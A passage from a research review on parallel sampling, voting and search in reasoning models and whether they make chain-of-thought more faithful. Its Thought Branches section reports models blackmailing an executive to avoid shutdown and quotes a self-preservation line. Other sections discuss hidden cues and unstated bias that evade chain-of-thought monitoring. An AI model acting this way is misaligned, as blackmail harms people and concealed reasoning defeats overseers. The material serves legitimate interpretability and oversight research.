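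The evidence comes from sampling 256 chains per problem from a 7B model on a hard maths competition. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one chain reached the correct answer, kept rising, but voting accuracy levelled off after about 20 chains. Voting accuracy levels off once there are enough chains to identify the model's most common answer to each problem, whether or not later chains contain new reasoning, so the plateau doesn't show that their reasoning was redundant.

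Their remedy is to have the model outline four approaches in a single text, where it can make sure they differ, and then write one chain for each.

| Method | Ordinary chains | Chains from outlines |
|---|---|---|
| One chain at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Vote of four | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| At least one of four correct | 47.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-8B reads all four | 48.8% | 50.8% |

The chains did become more varied. In a test with 256 chains per problem, the average number of different answers rose from 23.5 to 27.6. But individual chains also became 2.9 points more accurate, which may explain much of the improvement. The training reward for a set of outlines was the average accuracy of the chains that followed them, so four copies of the best outline would have scored at least as well as four different ones.

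### When an error spreads

Unlike independent chains, chains that exchange notes can copy one another's mistakes. A direct test would give a wrong but plausible note to chains on course for the right answer, then count how many switch. The closest measurements, from Luo and colleagues, are encouraging but weak.

In one test, all 16 chains for each of ten questions started from the first 30% of failed traces. With shared notes, 41.88% of the chains reached the right answer, compared with 28.75% without, so the notes helped even when every chain began badly. However, at the 28.75% rate, four or five chains in a typical group would have succeeded without notes, so there was probably good work to share.

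They also examined 32 chains by QwQ-32B on one AIME problem. After reading notes, 13 chains went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. But only seven chains had been right beforehand. Even if each of those had a one-in-three chance of switching to a wrong answer, all seven would stay correct about 6% of the time.

When the 14B model's chains exchanged notes only once, after 2,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three tests but fell from 48.6% to 45.8% on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the drop could be chance, and it doesn't show whether correct chains copied errors.

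Exchanging notes also makes agreement harder to interpret. If eight chains take the same number from one note, their eight votes are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

According to Zheng and colleagues, Google partly credited parallel thinking for its Gemini model's success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used parallel work on a far larger scale in September 2026, when its AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. They proved that solutions to the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can develop a singularity, where speeds become infinite in finite time.

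Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

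The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account on his weblog. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If 10,000 agents shared that work equally, each wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues often had their chains exchange notes every 4,000 tokens, but those notes may not be comparable to the messages OpenAI counted.

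MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents tried different approaches, exchanged intermediate findings and used Codex, the company's coding tool, to consolidate promising ideas. This sounds like the smaller systems' note-passing and merging, but the summary doesn't include which agents read which messages, how many worked on the approach that succeeded or how often a wrong finding spread.

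It is also unclear how much the cooperation contributed, since the model's own ability and the mathematicians' direction could account for much of the success. To measure the effect of cooperation, OpenAI would have to test agents that worked separately with the same model and the same number of tokens.

Because Lean checked the proof, an error that spread among the agents could have wasted their time but could not have survived in the accepted version. Human readers, however, have struggled to assess the proof. Two weeks after the announcement, Landymore (2026) reported on the news site Futurism that mathematicians were still working through it and found it nearly incomprehensible.

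## Whether sampling and search make the stated reasoning more faithful

Voting, verification and search mainly aim at more right answers. They might also make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, but this could mean three different things:

- Each trace becomes a better account of how the model reached that trace's answer.
- The trace that the user sees is what produced the returned answer.
- The traces together reveal an influence that a single trace leaves out.

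### A bias that every sample shares

In the earlier question about TVs, the right answer is 7.2%, and the prompt includes a remark that a professor believes it is 24%. Suppose the model always gives one of these two answers. The table shows how often a vote of 25 traces would be right, given invented accuracies for a single trace.

| Prompt | One trace | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| No remark | 70% | 98% |
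| Remark with a weak effect | 55% | 69% |
| Remark with a strong effect | 40% | 15% |

Without the remark, the mistakes are random, and the vote removes nearly all of them. With the strong remark, 24% becomes the most common answer, so the vote usually returns it. The remark then lowers accuracy by 30 points for a single trace but by 83 points for the vote. The samples are drawn independently, but they all come from a prompt that contains the remark. With the weak remark, the right answer is still the most common, so a larger vote would return it. Voting therefore removes a bias only if the bias is too weak to change the most common answer.

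In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a vote among five sampled answers on three small reasoning models with planted cues. On the MMLU questions that the models got right without a cue, the vote returned the planted wrong answer 55% of the time when that answer was in the question's metadata and 29% of the time when a user suggested it. On AIME, the rate for metadata was only 8%. These rates are averages, and the models differed widely. For an 8B model on MMLU, the vote raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points with two of the four kinds of cue and lowered it by 2 to 6 points with the other two.

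### Whether each trace becomes more faithful

When a program samples 20 independent traces, it generates each one exactly as it would generate a single trace. The average faithfulness of a trace should therefore not depend on how many the program samples, though one study seems to contradict this.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gave 100 GSM8K problems to four models and took votes of 1, 5 and 20 traces. It also asked each model to answer without reasoning. A trace scored 1 if its answer differed from this direct answer and 0 otherwise. This is a form of early answering, so it measures whether the reasoning changed the answer, not whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached it. A trace that changes a right answer to a wrong one also scores 1.

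| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 traces | Average score with 1, 5 and 20 traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.540, 0.510, 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.270, 0.891, 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.440, 0.476, 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.260, 0.212, 0.217 |

Mehta explains the jump for Claude Opus 4.5 as "overthinking", in which a model that has to produce several lines of reasoning second-guesses its correct first instinct. This can't be right for independent samples, because no trace has access to the others. If d is the direct answer and aᵢ is the answer of trace i, the expected average score is

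(1/N) Σ P(aᵢ ≠ d) = P(a₁ ≠ d)

which does not depend on N. Chance can't explain the jump either, since the standard error of the first score is only about 0.04.

The measurement seems faulty. With one trace per problem, Claude was right 78% of the time and differed from its direct answer 27% of the time, so its direct answers must have been right on at least 51% of the problems. With five traces per problem, only 10.9% of the traces matched the direct answer. If those traces were about as accurate as the vote, the direct answers were right on at most 37% of the problems. The request for a direct answer was the same in both conditions, so the direct answers should have been about equally accurate.

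Other details also look wrong. An accuracy of 74.3% is impossible with 100 problems, so some results are probably missing. The confidence intervals for single traces are less than half as wide as they should be for 100 yes-or-no scores. And 78% is very low for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on GSM8K, where the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.4% in the tests by Silver and colleagues. I suspect that some calls failed or returned text that the program could not read, and that the program counted many of these as changed answers. Mehta does not discuss this possibility. The study is therefore not good evidence on whether sampling changes the faithfulness of individual traces.

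The argument from independence doesn't apply to search or shared notes, because both change how the model writes each trace. They could make traces more or less faithful, and testing this would require comparing traces written with these methods to ordinary traces on the same questions.

### The trace that the user sees

After a vote, a program can show the user one of the traces that reached the winning answer. That trace may explain its own answer, but the program returned the answer because it had the most votes. Removing that trace before the vote would usually not have changed the result. The user also doesn't learn when a large minority of traces reached a different answer.

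Verifiers create a different problem because they select for high-scoring traces. Suppose a quarter of the traces that follow the professor mention the professor, and a verifier always gives higher scores to traces that don't. The best of four such traces would then mention the professor only if all four did, which has a probability of 0.4%. No individual trace has become less faithful, but the selection has filtered out nearly all the traces that mention the professor. A verifier that gave higher scores to those traces would have the opposite effect.

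Tree search shows the user a path without the branches the program dropped or the scores it used to drop them. When a model merges several chains, its final explanation may leave out which chain supplied the answer. A program could report the vote counts, scores and rejected branches accurately, because it has a record of them. That report would explain how the system chose among the reasoning traces, but not why the model wrote them.

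### Whether many traces reveal what one leaves out

Sampling several traces might reveal a cue that most of them leave out. The lowest rate of acknowledgment Young measured was for Step-3.5-Flash when it was given an answer and told that the answer was its own from earlier. It acknowledged this cue in 13.9% of the traces that adopted that answer. If each trace independently had that chance, at least one of 16 would acknowledge the cue 91% of the time. But if the model always acknowledged the cue on some questions and never on others, sampling more traces per question would not help.

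Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 samples per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. From these they estimated faithful@k, the chance that at least one of k samples mentions the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@k reached almost 0.9 at 16 samples for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the answer was in metadata or marked by black squares, more samples made little difference for any of the three. For Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, faithful@k rose with more samples for all three kinds of hint.

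They argue that the rising curves show incomplete explanations rather than "randomly occurring faithfulness", but the curves can't show this. A model that mentions the professor at random in 13% of its traces would also reach 0.89 with 16 samples, and one that almost never mentions the metadata would stay flat. The judge's errors also accumulate across samples. If it wrongly found an acknowledgment in 5% of traces that contained none, it would find at least one in a set of 16 such traces 56% of the time. The judge in this study was unreliable, so the exact values deserve little weight.

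Reading many traces can still help someone check a model for hidden influences, since one mention of the professor is a good reason to rerun the question without the remark. But that mention doesn't make the other 15 traces faithful or show how strongly the cue affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared mentions of a cue with the strength of its effect and found a correlation near zero, but with only 30 usable cases the result is inconclusive.

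### Resampling from inside a trace

Sampling can also test a reason that a trace does state. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, used it on a scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. As in the study of thought anchors, they compared the outcomes with and without each sentence. They added a step for cases where the idea in a removed sentence came back later in the trace, cutting the trace there and sampling again until the idea stayed out.

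This matters because a model often restates an idea after someone removes it. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", stayed out after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003, or roughly 2 to 4 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Sentences about planning the threat had more influence.

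The survival statements therefore contributed little to the blackmail, even though they read like its motive. A survival motive could still act inside the model, whether or not the text mentions it. Macar and colleagues raise the same caveat and call the result a null finding.

They also compared resampling with editing by hand. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces had average effects near zero, while sentences that the model itself had produced when resampled at that point sometimes eliminated blackmail altogether. A model's next token depends only on the text, so the resampled sentences must work better because their wording fits what came before.

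The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion. In the blackmail cases, resampled sentences had no visible effect 11.4% of the time, compared with 24.5% to 27.6% for the other sentences, but they changed the model's plan about as often (67.4%, compared with 62.0% to 64.7%). Tests with planted sentences may therefore underestimate how much a model relies on its reasoning, though in some settings probably by less than the blackmail averages suggest.

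In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects reasoning that never mentions it. They took 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's wrong opinion swayed a 14B model, and for each question they chose one trace that followed the opinion without mentioning it. They then removed the opinion from the question, kept the first few sentences of the trace and let the model continue. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model chose the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in hinted traces. They conclude that the hint slightly biases many small choices, so there may be no single false sentence to find.

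Macar and colleagues chose only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so part of the rise comes from that selection, just as the potential rises in successful traces. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. The lack of sudden jumps is better evidence for a gradual influence.

In a final experiment, sampling many traces exposed a bias that almost none of them stated. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job based on eight résumés, and the researchers changed only the name on each. They drew 500 traces for each version, grouped similar sentences and estimated how each group changed the decision. For instance, calling a candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. The frequency of each group differed between a Black woman's name and a white man's name, and these differences partly matched the groups' effects on the decision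 (a correlation of 0.25). On average, the sentences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the effect of the name, though this was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

A single trace might therefore give a reason that did affect the decision, while the name affected whether the model produced that reason. The researchers could detect this only because they knew to change the name. The comparison also takes thousands of samples, so it suits audits better than everyday use.

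### Splitting a question into separate parts

Some methods aim to make the reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, had an early Anthropic model break questions into smaller ones. To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, it generates a question about when each band formed, then compares the answers, 1996 and 2004. In one version, the model writes everything in a single context. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each smaller question in a new context without the original question, so a professor's remark in the original can't directly affect those answers.

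| Result | Ordinary chain | Parts in one context | Parts in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when a user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points but more than halved the damage from the suggestion. The single-context version depended more on its steps than an ordinary chain did, yet the suggestion swayed it more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rate the single-context version as more faithful overall because they average several measures with equal weight. That ranking is weak, since it would change if hidden cues were given most of the weight. The stronger effect of planted mistakes is also a drawback whenever a step is wrong.

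In factored decomposition, the model sees the full question both when it chooses the subquestions and when it combines their answers. A user's suggestion in the full question can affect which subquestions it asks or which answers it ignores, and the final list of subquestions won't show this.

### Training a model to ignore the cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried to remove the influence of cues on a model's reasoning. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer questions without a cue, then added a user's suggestion to each question and trained the model to give its original reasoning. This training doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue.

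For suggested answers, this difference fell from 23 points to 3 on new tasks. For eight other kinds of bias that were not in the training data, the average fell from 43 points to 27. Training on the model's ordinary answers, with no cues, also lowered these figures, to 16 and 38, so the method accounts for only part of the improvement. Accuracy on questions without cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as after the ordinary training.

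Training made the reasoning more faithful by reducing the influence of cues, but the model did not mention them more often. In the responses that the researchers checked, it mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the cases where it followed one before training and in none afterwards. Any remaining influence still goes unmentioned, and some kinds barely decreased. When the model judged which of two responses was better, reversing their order changed its verdict 51% of the time before training and 49% after.

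The method also needs a version of the question without the cue, which is impossible for a bias towards the first option because one option always comes first. Making a model more consistent can also preserve unwanted behaviour. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support training models to behave consistently across related questions, but they cite an experiment in which such training made test models more inclined to agree with users.

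### Running the reasoning as a program

A program can also guarantee that the stated steps produce the answer. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a graph of numbers and operations instead of prose. For the TV question, the graph would contain 30%, 24% and a multiplication. Ordinary software then runs the graph and returns the result, so the model cannot calculate one thing and report another.

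The researchers trained four small models this way and compared average accuracy with two kinds of training on ordinary reasoning.

| Test | Trained on worked solutions | Reinforcement learning on text | Graph method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K+ (altered arithmetic) | 24% | 8% | 35% |
| iGSM (generated word problems) | 49% | 32% | 59% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 48% | 10% | 61% |
| MATH | 40% | 61% | 19% |

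The graphs worked well on problems with a clear structure but very badly on MATH. Senatorov and colleagues attribute the MATH results partly to memorised solutions, which may help the models that write prose. Some competition problems may also be hard to express as a short calculation. Voting over 16 graphs per problem still raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K+ from 43.9% to 47.0%.

To test faithfulness, the researchers had the models state an answer after writing the graph. They then edited the graph and checked whether the stated answer matched the graph's result both before and after the edit. It matched both times in 48% of cases on iGSM, 40% on MATH and 52% on ProofWriter. The graph is therefore a reliable account of the answer only when software runs it, because a model that reads its own graph may report an answer that doesn't follow from it.

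The models never passed this test on GSM8K+, where each problem redefines the arithmetic signs. A plus sign might mean "add and then subtract 2", for example, which makes 8 + 5 equal 11. When software ran Qwen3-4B's graphs under the new rules, 44.3% gave the right result, but only 0.2% of the model's stated answers were right. Its stated answers matched the original GSM8K answers 42.0% of the time, and Senatorov and colleagues infer that the model had memorised them. But the graphs would also give the original answers under ordinary arithmetic, so the test can't show whether the model memorised the answers or worked through its graph and ignored the new rules.

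Running the graph also doesn't explain why the model chose that graph. If the professor's remark leads the model to leave out the multiplication, the software will run the faulty graph correctly and return 24%. The graph will have caused that answer, but it won't contain the remark that caused the mistake.
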